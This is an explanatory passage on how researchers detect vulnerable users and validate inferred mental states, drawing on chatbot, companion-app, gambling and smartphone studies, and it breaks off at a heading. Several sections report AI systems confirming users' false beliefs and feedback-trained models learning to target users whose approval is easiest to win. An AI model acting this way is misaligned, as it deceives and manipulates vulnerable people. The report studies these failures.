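Researchers can measure over-reliance by planting errors and checking whether users accept them, but no comparable test exists for vulnerability. Vulnerability can also mean belonging to a group at higher risk, being in a temporary crisis, or being open to one particular kind of influence. Each needs a different label, so a detector trained to find one can be useless for the others.

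### Three kinds of label

Membership of a group changes slowly, so one label can be used for months or years. ChatGPT has a version for teenagers that turns on when a user gives an age under 18 or the software estimates one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. A date of birth is the natural label for such an estimate and is easy to verify if the user supplies proof. Developers can use a diagnosis of depression or a high score on a gambling questionnaire in much the same way, although both describe only a period of someone's life.

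Software that must recognise a crisis on the day it happens needs training labels that include the time of each crisis. It doesn't help to know only that a teenager was suicidal at some point last spring. The teen version of ChatGPT is meant to alert parents to conversations about self-harm. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested this with more than a dozen accounts and reported that alerts often came late or never, and that the only ones to arrive were for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI disputes the test, The Indian Express reports, because linking a parent's account can take hours and much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. If Common Sense Media is right, the software could eventually identify a troubled teenager but could not detect a crisis on the day it happened.

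Susceptibility is the hardest to label because it is the difference between what a person does when influenced and what they would have done otherwise, and only one of these happens. Suppose a betting company sends a free bet to a random half of its customers. Among heavy gamblers, 60% of those who get the offer deposit money that day, compared with 58% of those who don't. Among occasional gamblers, the figures are 15% and 5%. A model trained to predict deposits would pick out the heavy gamblers, but the offer raises their deposit rate by only 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for occasional gamblers. The heavy gamblers may well be more vulnerable, since they have more to lose, but they are less susceptible to this offer. Even with this experiment, no individual customer can be labelled, because each one either got the offer that day or didn't.

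### Conversations with Claude

The largest published attempt to find vulnerability in conversations comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers mainly wanted to know how often a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, values that are not their own or actions they would regret. They call this disempowerment, and looked for the potential for three kinds of it:

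| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Example rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI may lead the user to believe something false | The AI confirms that there is a government plot against the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | The user leaves many decisions across their life to the AI |

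Sharma and colleagues illustrate the three with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't believe that. Or they might be clear about their views but short of time, so they ask the assistant to write their public comment and submit something that doesn't express those views.

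The researchers treat vulnerability as an "amplifying factor", something that may make disempowerment more likely without being an instance of it. The other amplifying factors are attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The vulnerability scale has four levels. "None" describes a stable user with manageable stress; "mild", a user under some stress who is coping; "moderate", a user with acute distress, a major disruption or impaired judgement; and "severe", a user in an acute crisis or facing an imminent threat to their safety.

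A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the rest and rated the level of every kind of potential and every amplifying factor in each. It then described what had happened in the conversations. Software clustered and summarised these descriptions so that the researchers could study common patterns without reading private chats.

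About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which would be around 5,000 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential for disempowerment was rarer. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

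Disempowerment potential was more common at higher levels of vulnerability. This is consistent with vulnerable people being at greater risk, but the same model rated both from the same transcript. If emotional language tends to raise the model's ratings on any scale, the two ratings will be correlated even if vulnerable users are no more likely to come to harm.

### How good the ratings are

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of people who read the same conversations, and more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels: "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". A program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. In ordinary traffic, where one conversation in 300 is severe, it would pass 99.7% of the time. The evaluation set may well have contained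 a larger share of serious cases, which would make the test harder, but agreement within one level is still weak evidence that the model reliably finds the severe ones.

The first filter also dropped about 10% of the conversations with anything moderate or severe in them, so those never reached the larger model. Other conversations were wrongly classified as ones in which users treated Claude as an authority. When the researchers examined this category, they found a sizeable group in which the user was in charge and had Claude call them "Master".

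Human agreement is also limited as evidence here, because the people and the model both judged transcripts, which mostly show only the vulnerability that users chose to disclose. The clusters of severe cases describe users who said they wanted to die, had nobody to turn to or were living with an abusive partner. The people and the model would all give a rating of "none" to a user in the same position who asked only for help with a spreadsheet.

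Changes over time are hard to interpret when a detector depends on disclosure, because a rise in detected vulnerability could reflect more distress or more willingness to talk about it. The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that signs of vulnerability had become considerably more common. People's lives may have got worse, though the researchers think that unlikely. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

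### Potential, harm and approval

Most of the study's figures measure potential harm because the researchers saw one conversation at a time. Someone who gets a complete script for breaking up with their partner may send it, rewrite it or decide not to break up, and the conversation usually ends before any of these happens.

Sharma and colleagues found some conversations in which harm seemed to have happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had taken on distorted beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because the method detects harm only if the user returns to the same conversation and says something revealing. The researchers found no cases of distorted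 value judgements, but people who have absorbed someone else's values have no particular reason to mention it.

Approval ratings were not a reliable sign of the problem. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. When the transcript suggested that harm had occurred, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, while those with distorted actions or value judgements scored well below.

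The difference makes sense because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong and can give a thumbs-down, while someone who now believes that their neighbours are spying on them thinks the chatbot has helped. A developer who used thumbs-down ratings as labels for harm would therefore find the users who had noticed the harm and miss most of those who hadn't.

The finding is limited because people who leave feedback are not typical and their ratings apply to the whole conversation. A user may have liked the warmth of a reply rather than the part that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The finding is still a warning against using approval as a training target, and in simulations, models trained on user feedback have learnt to single out the users whose approval is easiest to win.

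### Companion apps

Researchers need longer histories from the same people to see a habit forming, because a week of separate conversations cannot show it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such histories from users of Character.AI and Replika, two apps that people use for friendship, romance and role-play. After removing transcripts that were only role-play, the researchers had 114 transcripts donated by 110 adults.

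They assessed separately whether the user showed signs of emotional over-reliance and whether the relationship with the AI had done visible harm. Emotional over-reliance means reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. (Elsewhere, "over-reliance" means following a wrong answer, but here there is no right answer to compare with.) They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours for the first question and 35 kinds of harm for the second. Three to five people marked every message in each transcript, and a mark counted if most of them agreed.

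At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the transcripts (63.2%), and visible harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The behaviours occurred in 9.8% of users' messages, but five transcripts contained more than 60% of the messages with these behaviours.

Sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion together account for 62% of all the marks. Both are what these apps are for, so the 63.2% shouldn't be read as the share of users with a problem. One user was marked as treating the AI as a genuine companion for asking a character about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues say that neither behaviour is harmful on its own, and suggest looking for combinations, such as companionship together with deference and distress.

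They also looked at which behaviours occurred alongside which harms, and found that emotional dependence on the AI most often went with "dependency". The definitions nearly guarantee this, because the list of harms includes dependency and attachment. The individual cases are more informative. One user who was confiding in a chatbot about a painful relationship said it was sad to be talking to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Another had just found out that his wife was cheating on him, and became distressed when Replika answered by asking for his name. The first user was lonely before the conversation began, whereas the second was hurt by a bad reply and would probably have been better served by a chatbot he could rely on more.

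### Detecting the behaviours automatically

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether openly available language models could find the 14 behaviours. They measured this by the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall, another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that finds 60% of cases and is right 80% of the time it flags one has an F1 of 0.69. The researchers required an F1 of at least 0.70 and balanced performance on both classes, and 12 of the 14 behaviours met this standard with at least one model and prompting method. The F1 was 0.93 for detecting users who let the AI make emotional judgements on their behalf, and 0.70 for detecting those who treated it as a genuine companion.

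These scores are optimistic for two reasons. They come from the best of many configurations, which was chosen using the same messages it was scored on. The behaviour also appeared in one in five test messages, whereas emotional deference occurs in about one in 146. The researchers warn that the precision would not carry over to real use, where a larger share of the flags would be false.

No model found a single case of the other two behaviours, which were telling the AI that one doesn't need to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the app. This may not mean much, because the researchers had only five examples of the first and one of the second. But compulsive use would be easier to see in a record of when someone opens the app than in what they type, and a person who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it.

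The data were not well suited to finding habits either. Of the original 130 donors, 63 had usable timestamps, and half of those had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. Seeing dependence develop would require weeks of data from most participants.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI has far more data than any outside researcher, but publishes only totals. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

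| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three rows can't be added together because some users appear in more than one. OpenAI's figures also can't be compared with Anthropic's figures for Claude, because a user who shows distress in one of twenty conversations in a week counts fully in OpenAI's share of users but as one conversation in twenty in Anthropic's figures.

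OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that finding a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false positives. It also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were good. This is not a check on the figures in the table, because the clinicians were not deciding whether the users were suicidal, psychotic or too attached.

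The later news is also mostly about replies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and announces a feature that will let adults name a trusted contact. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a new test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, whose criteria include whether the chatbot recognises urgency. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. A simulation is a reasonable way to test replies because its designers know what condition the imaginary user is in, but it cannot show how many real users are in that condition.

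In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, multiplying it by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies a rate from October 2025 to a later and larger group of users and treats possible signs as confirmed cases. The true number could be much higher or lower. Outsiders cannot find out, and Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of this ignorance on the companies' secrecy.

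### Gambling accounts

An online gambling account records every deposit, bet, win, loss and login. Some of these correspond closely to what clinicians ask about, so a gambling company can look for signs of a problem without relying on customers to report them. *Chasing losses*, for example, means gambling more to win back money already lost. In an account, it might appear as a customer who deposits £50, loses it, and deposits another £50 within ten minutes, three times in an evening. This pattern doesn't prove that the customer was chasing losses, because they may have planned to spend the full amount and deposited it in stages. But someone who does this every night, in longer sessions and with larger deposits, is more likely to have a gambling problem than someone who did it once.

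To train a detector, researchers summarise each account over weeks or months, using measures such as losses per day, deposits per session, session length, and how much bet sizes vary. They then label the accounts, usually with one of two kinds of label.

The first label is a score on a questionnaire, most often the Problem Gambling Severity Index. It has nine questions about the past year, such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back to try to recover losses, or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), so the total runs from 0 to 27, and 8 or more conventionally indicates problem gambling. The second label is self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the company to block them from gambling for a period.

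Murch, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec*, used the questionnaire with 9,145 customers of the province's public gambling site. They calculated 144 measures from the previous 12 months of each account. Their best model had an AUC of 0.84 for identifying people who scored 5 or more and 0.83 for those who scored 8 or more. The most useful measures included how often people bet, how much their betting varied and how often they came back to the site. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling with account-based player data in an online casino setting*, did something similar with 1,287 customers of a European casino. Those who reported problems lost more per day and per session, made more deposits per session, and emptied their accounts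 more often.

An AUC of 0.84 is good compared with most attempts to infer a condition from behaviour. One reason may be that the questionnaire and the account data partly cover the same events. For example, someone who truthfully answers that they often go back to win back losses is describing a pattern in their deposits. Because the account data and the questions cover the same year, the study shows that software can recognise a current problem, but not that it can predict a future one.

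### Who is flagged depends on the label

Self-exclusion comes with a date, so researchers can test whether behaviour before that date predicts it. *Predicting Self-exclusion Among Online Gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) followed 25,720 customers in six countries, of whom 414 (1.6%) later excluded themselves. Across countries, the predictors were earlier self-exclusions, changes to the customer's own spending limits, the number of payment methods used, deposits per session, and the variety of games played. In five of the six countries, adding the amounts that people bet, lost and deposited did not significantly improve the prediction.

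It would be odd if losing a lot of money had nothing to do with gambling problems, and the questionnaire studies suggest that it does. The likely explanation is that self-exclusion requires a person to want help, or at least a break, and to know where the button is. Someone who has used the company's safety tools before is more likely to use them again. Three invented customers show what this does to a detector:

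| Customer | Account over the past year | Questionnaire score | Self-excludes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa | Loses £900 a month and deposits again within minutes of running out | 11 | No |
| Farid | Loses £40 a month and has lowered his own limit twice | 2 | Yes, before his exams |
| Grace | Loses £30 a month here and £800 on another company's site | 12 | No |

A model trained on questionnaire scores would learn to flag Ewa. One trained on self-exclusion would learn to flag Farid, who is careful with money, but not Ewa. Neither would find Grace from this account, although training on the questionnaire would penalise the model for missing her. Lowering the questionnaire cut-off from 8 to 5 adds people with milder problems, and whether to flag them depends on what the company will do next. A message about spending limits seems harmless enough for someone who scores 5, but closing their account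 might not be.

Questionnaire scores are closer to what most people mean by a gambling problem, but they depend on honest answers. Customers who suspect that the company will restrict their accounts have a reason to understate their problems. Customers also have to agree to take part, and those hiding their gambling from their families may be the least likely to agree. Companies can use the same customer records for marketing, which was the subject of the Sky Betting case in England.

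### Phones

Phones can record more of a person's behaviour than gambling sites can, because people carry them almost everywhere. *Passive sensing* means collecting data from a phone's sensors and usage records without asking the owner to do anything. Depression often makes people sleep badly, go out less and withdraw from others, so researchers look for its effects in location, movement, screen use and the timing of calls. They usually label the data with scores from the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about symptoms in the past two weeks, which is scored from 0 to 27.

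One common measure is how evenly a person divides their time between places, called location entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. Someone who spends half their time at home and a quarter at each of two other places has an entropy of 1.04. If they then spend 90% of their time at home and 5% at each of the other places, the entropy falls to 0.39. Dividing by the highest possible value for three places, 1.10, gives 0.95 and 0.36.

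In an early study, *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had two weeks of adequate phone data from 28 adults. A single measure, how evenly people divided their time among places, adjusted for the number of places, separated those with at least mild depressive symptoms from the rest with 86.5% accuracy. However, the sample was so small that each person accounts for more than three percentage points of that accuracy.

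The same approach did much worse on a large and varied group. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) got an AUC of 0.82 from the movements of 57 students. When they applied the same procedure to 5,262 people across the United States, the AUC was 0.57, only slightly better than chance.

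The entropy example suggests why. Students at one university have similar timetables, so a student who stays in all day is behaving unusually. In the wider population, someone who spends 90% of their time at home may be depressed, retired, working remotely, caring for a baby or recovering from flu. Comparing people with their own past instead of with each other would remove the permanent differences, but new parents and people with flu would still look like people becoming depressed.

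More recent work has not produced a precise depression detector either. Ringwald, King and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology*, followed more than 500 adults for about two weeks and compared sensor data with questionnaires on several kinds of mental health problem. The correlations were mostly around 0.3 to 0.4, so the sensors accounted for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation. The correlations were also not specific to depression, since staying at home and using the phone less regularly can accompany many conditions. Such data can be useful in research on groups but are a poor basis for telling one person that they are depressed.

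### Social media and medical records

Predictions based on what people write can be checked against medical records instead of questionnaires. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, studied 683 hospital patients who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. A model that used only posts written before the first diagnosis had an AUC of 0.69, which rose to 0.72 when it used only posts from the last six months of that period. Its predictions were better than chance up to three months before the diagnosis.

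The paper points out that screening questionnaires do about as well as the Facebook model when judged against medical records. This is partly a good result for the model, but it also suggests that questionnaires and records disagree about who is depressed. Records miss people who never see a doctor, and a doctor may note a diagnosis long after the symptoms began, so a model that flags a depressed patient who has not been diagnosed is counted as wrong.

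Language markers of depression also transfer poorly between groups. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared posts by Black and White Americans who had answered a depression questionnaire. Among White participants, those who were more depressed used "I" and related words more often, as in many earlier studies, but this pattern did not appear among Black participants. Models did badly on Black participants' posts even when trained only on posts from that group. More varied training data, the usual remedy for this kind of failure, would therefore not have been enough here, at least with these measures of language and this amount of data.

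### Before or after the person knows

A detector is most valuable if it flags a problem before the person recognises it. People usually go to the doctor because they have already realised that something is wrong, and those who exclude themselves from a gambling site already have some idea of why. A prediction made before a diagnosis or self-exclusion may therefore still come after the person has recognised the problem, though such predictions are often presented as evidence of early detection. For example, a Facebook post that predicts a diagnosis three months ahead may have been written after months of private worry. To show that the software flagged the problem first, researchers would have to ask people repeatedly whether they thought they had a problem and compare the date they first said yes with the date of the flag. None of the studies described here did this.

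Without such a test, the best guide is what each signal consists of. Signals from conversations are the most likely to repeat what the person already knows, because they are usually disclosures. Detecting them can still be useful, because the people who might help may not have heard the disclosure. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. She had described her state to ChatGPT, so software didn't need to infer it from subtle clues, but her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how serious her condition was.

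Delusions are an exception because users can reveal them without reporting a problem, for example by repeatedly asking for confirmation that strangers are following them. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to hold them, so a reader of the transcript may well recognise the problem before the user does. But some people who say they are being followed are right, so the reader has to judge whether the belief is false.

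Some signals in a gambling account repeat what the customer has already said. An earlier self-exclusion is close to admitting a problem, so a model that relies on it mainly finds people who have already asked for help. Repeated deposits after losses are a better candidate for an early sign, because a customer can make them every night for a month and still believe they are winning overall. Someone who denies having a problem can still score high on the nine-question index, since most of its questions are about particular events and feelings.

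Of the three sources, phone sensors depend least on what people say, so in principle they could give the earliest warning. A person might start to sleep later and go out less without noticing the change. But phone sensors are also the least accurate of the three outside small groups of similar people, and the owner's account of two weeks of low activity is often a better explanation than anything in the sensor data.

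## How to check an inferred state that the person cannot confirm

Developers who can't use people's own accounts as ground truth can easily end up making a claim that nobody can test. Suppose a company sells software that detects when office workers defer to a chatbot. The chatbot tells Hana that a supplier's contract has a 60-day notice period, and she pastes this into an email five seconds later. The software flags her, but she says she checked the contract. The company might reason as follows:

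1. People are poor judges of whether they are deferring, so we trained our model on behaviour instead.
2. The model classifies Hana as deferring.
3. Hana denies it.
4. People are poor judges of whether they are deferring, so her denial doesn't count against the model.

The company uses the same premise twice, although each step sounds reasonable. The second time, it uses the premise to dismiss an objection to the model from the person best placed to make one. If Hana had agreed, the company would probably have counted that as a success, so nothing she says can count as a failure. The company could use the same argument to defend software that flagged people at random.

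If the company dismisses users' denials as uninformative, it can't treat their admissions as confirmation. Suppose 80% of users deny deferring whether or not they did. The other 20% then admit it whether or not they did, so neither answer helps the company determine whether a user deferred.

A denial is probably weak evidence rather than worthless. Suppose 70% of people who deferred would deny it, as would 90% of those who didn't, and the company starts with a 50% estimate that Hana deferred. Her denial lowers that estimate to 44% (0.7 ÷ 1.6), while an admission would raise it to 75% (0.3 ÷ 0.4). The 70% and 90% are invented, and to find the real figures the company would need a way to tell who deferred without relying on the model or the user.

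Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the same difficulty for algorithms in general. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data don't directly measure. Developers can't judge from behaviour alone whether the algorithm is achieving such a goal, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to sonar, which can turn an echo's return time into a distance only because physicists know how sound travels in water. Developers likewise need a theory of how the state produces the behaviour, and evidence that the theory is right.

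### Repeatability

The easiest test is to run the software twice on the same recording. If it scores a caller's frustration at 30 and then at 70, at least one score is wrong, whatever the caller felt.

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, ran this test on 15 customer-service calls divided into 552 segments. Three language models each scored every segment four times with identical settings. The researchers examined 213 metrics, including measures of emotion, personality, engagement and turn length.

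They measured repeatability by the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between segments rather than from the model's inconsistency:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

B measures how much the segments' average scores differ, W measures how much repeated scores of the same segment differ, and k is the number of runs. Both B and W are mean squares, a statistical measure of variation. If B is 11, W is 3 and there are four runs, the ICC is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. A model that always gave a segment the same score would have a W of 0 and an ICC of 1.

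The researchers required an ICC of at least 0.9 in all three models, and only 31 of the 213 metrics (14.6%) met that standard. Individually, Gemini 2.0 Flash met it on 46 metrics, GPT-4o audio on 88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 126. Another 26 metrics scored below 0.5 in all three models. These examples come from the paper's appendix:

| Metric | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
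| Number of words in the current turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Risk that the conversation will escalate | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.985 |
| How positive or negative the emotion is | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| User's frustration | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.658 |
| Consultant's empathy | 0.366 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Change in emotional arousal since the previous turn | 0.013 | −0.048 | 0.173 |

The headline figure of 31 is, if anything, generous, because according to the appendix, more than half of the metrics that passed count or measure things like words, sentences or turns, which ordinary software can do exactly. The scores for emotional change did worst, probably because subtracting one noisy score from another keeps the noise of both and removes most of what they have in common. This is a serious weakness because sudden changes in mood are especially useful for an assistant to notice.

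All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the number of personalisation metrics that reached 0.9, most of them personality ratings, fell from 11 with Gemini 2.0 to 4 with Gemini 2.5. A company that changes its underlying model therefore has to repeat the test.

### One score or the average of ten

A metric that fails for single scores can still be useful as an average. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the reliability of the average of k scores from r, the reliability of one:

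reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a reliability of 0.4 for a single score, the average of ten has a reliability of 4 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.87.

A single score is too noisy to use. Suppose frustration scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. With a reliability of 0.4, real differences between segments account for 40 of that variance and noise for 60, which gives standard deviations of 6.3 for real differences and 7.7 for noise. If a segment scores 60, the average of many more runs could plausibly lie anywhere from 45 to 75, so an assistant that steps in at 60 would often be reacting to chance. Averaging ten runs narrows the range to about 55 to 65. Unreliable scores also weaken any correlation with other measures, as the attenuation formula predicts.

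In the call-centre study, 89 metrics met the standard in all three models when the researchers averaged four runs. Krzemińska and colleagues consider such averages suitable for studying conversations afterwards, but less practical for an assistant that must respond during a call.

Averaging ten runs on the same segment estimates the caller's state at that moment, but takes ten times the computation. If the ten runs each use a different segment, the average estimates the caller's usual state and can hide the minute when they lost their temper. Neither average removes an error that the model makes every time, such as mistaking a loud voice for an angry one.

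Repeatability is therefore necessary but proves little. GPT-4o audio's ratings of callers' openness to experience had an ICC of 0.999, but that doesn't mean a short call about a phone contract reveals someone's personality almost perfectly. Simpler classifiers such as logistic regression always give the same output for the same input, so they pass a repeatability test automatically. A more informative test for them is to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as starting the time window one second later, and check whether the score changes.

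### Agreement between independent measures

Two measures of the same state should agree, even if they work differently. Of the 31 repeatable metrics, only nine had nearly identical values in all three pairs of models, and five differed to an unacceptable degree in every pair. Two models can each be consistent and still give the same caller quite different scores, so at least one must be wrong.

Agreement between language models would still be fairly weak evidence, because models that learn from similar text may learn the same stereotypes about how a frustrated person talks. Agreement between measures that go wrong for different reasons is more convincing. For Hana, the company could compare the model's flag with the document system's record of who opened the contract, and could ask her where the notice period appears.

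Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook that combined evidence in this way. For White users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by White friends, and the reverse was true for Black users. The pattern remained after the auditors controlled for users' interest in their friends' posts. One explanation was that the algorithm had learnt from clicks that people make automatically, without considering what they prefer.

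Several findings supported this. Users told the auditors that they valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory experiment, people's choices seemed more biased under time pressure. The survey alone would have been weak evidence, since few people like to admit a racial preference, but a wish to look good doesn't explain the effect of time pressure.

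The time-pressure experiment also suggests that detectors in general can be tested by bringing about the state and seeing whether the score rises. A company could tell half of its volunteers to check every answer and the other half to work as fast as they can. If the model flags both halves equally often, it isn't detecting whether people check.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also recommend asking a small sample of people what they want, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to everyone else. This still relies on self-report, but it can work for questions that people answer accurately. For example, a developer could wait a minute after each of 500 users pastes something, ask whether they opened another source, and verify some of the answers.

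### New people, new settings and later events

A model can pass these tests and still have learnt the habits of the people in the study. To check for this, developers can train it on one group and test it on another, preferably at a different company or in a different country. The phone-location measures that identified depressed students failed when researchers applied the same procedure to a national sample.

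*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out that people often change their behaviour in response to a system, based on their best guess about how it works. If Hana learns that a detector warns her when she pastes within five seconds, she may start waiting for six. The detector will then flag her less often, though she isn't checking any more than before. Developers therefore need to test the detector again after users have found out about it.

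Another test is whether the model predicts a later outcome that wasn't among its inputs. If Hana let the chatbot's judgement replace her own, the next day she should explain the notice period less well than colleagues who used the same answer but weren't flagged. The model should also predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming that people who pasted quickly last week will do so again.

Acting on a prediction can make it look wrong. If a betting company phones every customer it flags and half of them then bet less, many correct flags will look like false alarms. The company could avoid this by recording flags for a month without acting on them, but that would be hard to justify if the flags concerned suicide. In such cases it could help everyone it flags and randomise only the type of help, although this would test the help more than the flags.

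### Randomising the influence

Susceptibility needs a different kind of test, which is to randomise the influence among people the model flags and among people it doesn't. Suppose a charity's software labels 1,000 of 2,000 users as susceptible, and the charity shows a persuasive message to a random half of each group. With invented figures, the share who donate might be:

| | Saw the message | Did not see it | Effect of the message |
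|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as susceptible | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Not flagged | 22% | 20% | 2 points |

The message raised the donation rate by 13 percentage points more in the flagged group than in the unflagged group (95% confidence interval about 5 to 21), which supports the label. If 38% of the flagged users had donated without seeing the message, the software would have found generous people rather than susceptible ones. The interval is wide even with 500 people in each cell, so a small trial could easily miss a real difference.

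Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, did this kind of analysis with real data. Over two years, the City University of New York sent reminders to randomly chosen community-college students who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. The researchers estimated how much the reminders would affect different students, always testing the estimates on students whose results they had not used to make them. They could then work out how many students would have applied by the deadline if the university had sent reminders to only half of them. These are the figures for 2017, with 25,167 students:

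| Who gets reminders | Share applying by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to apply anyway | About 38.5% |
| A random half (midpoint of nobody and everybody) | About 40% |
| The half with the largest predicted effect | 41.2% |
| Everybody | About 43% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need reminders most worked less well than choosing at random. Many of them were apparently unlikely to apply whatever the university sent. Athey and colleagues cite a similar finding from marketing, where offers to the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than offers to those with the largest estimated response.

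Even a successful trial can only check the predictions for groups, not for individual students. The predictions also exaggerated the differences between students, which were about 55% to 79% as large as predicted, depending on the analysis. The predictions were useful for ranking students, but the individual numbers were not reliable.

It is also not obvious that the students who responded most were more open to influence in a psychological sense. The researchers got their best results from a simple model in which the reminder gives everyone the same push:

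chance of applying = logistic(a + b)

Here a reflects how likely the student was to apply anyway, and b is the push, which is the same for everyone. If b is 0.3, an invented value, a student with a 50% chance of applying rises to 57%, while one with a 5% chance rises only to 6.6%. The first student responds more because they were already close to applying. A detector that passes the randomised test may therefore have found people who are undecided rather than people who are easy to influence in general. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether the same people also respond more to other influences, on decisions where they aren't undecided.

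### Rare states and false alarms

A detector can do well on all these tests and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if the state is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 300,000 conversations come from users in severe distress, which is about the share that researchers found to show severe vulnerability in conversations with Claude. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives these results:

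| | In severe distress | Not in severe distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 2,990 | 3,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 296,010 | 296,110 |

Only 900 of the 3,890 flags, or about 23%, are right. The detector is wrong about 1% of the people who aren't in distress, but they outnumber the people in distress 299 to 1. Its specificity would have to be about 99.7% for half of its flags to be right, and about 99.97% for 90% of them to be right.

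A small test can't establish specificities like these. A developer who sees no false alarms in 300 ordinary conversations can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%, and a 1% rate produced the 2,990 false alarms.

Given these numbers, it would also be a mistake to discount denials. If the company assumed that everyone it flagged was in distress, it would overrule 2,990 people who could truthfully say that they weren't. However unreliable people's self-reports are in general, the company has to compare them with the detector, which here is wrong about three in four of the people it flags.

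A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose everyone flagged goes through another test with the same sensitivity and specificity but unrelated errors. It would keep 810 of the 900 correct flags and about 30 of the 2,990 false ones, so 96% of the remaining flags would be right. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 23%. Two language models reading the same transcript would probably share some mistakes, which would put the figure between 23% and 96%.

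### Two readings of a successful prediction

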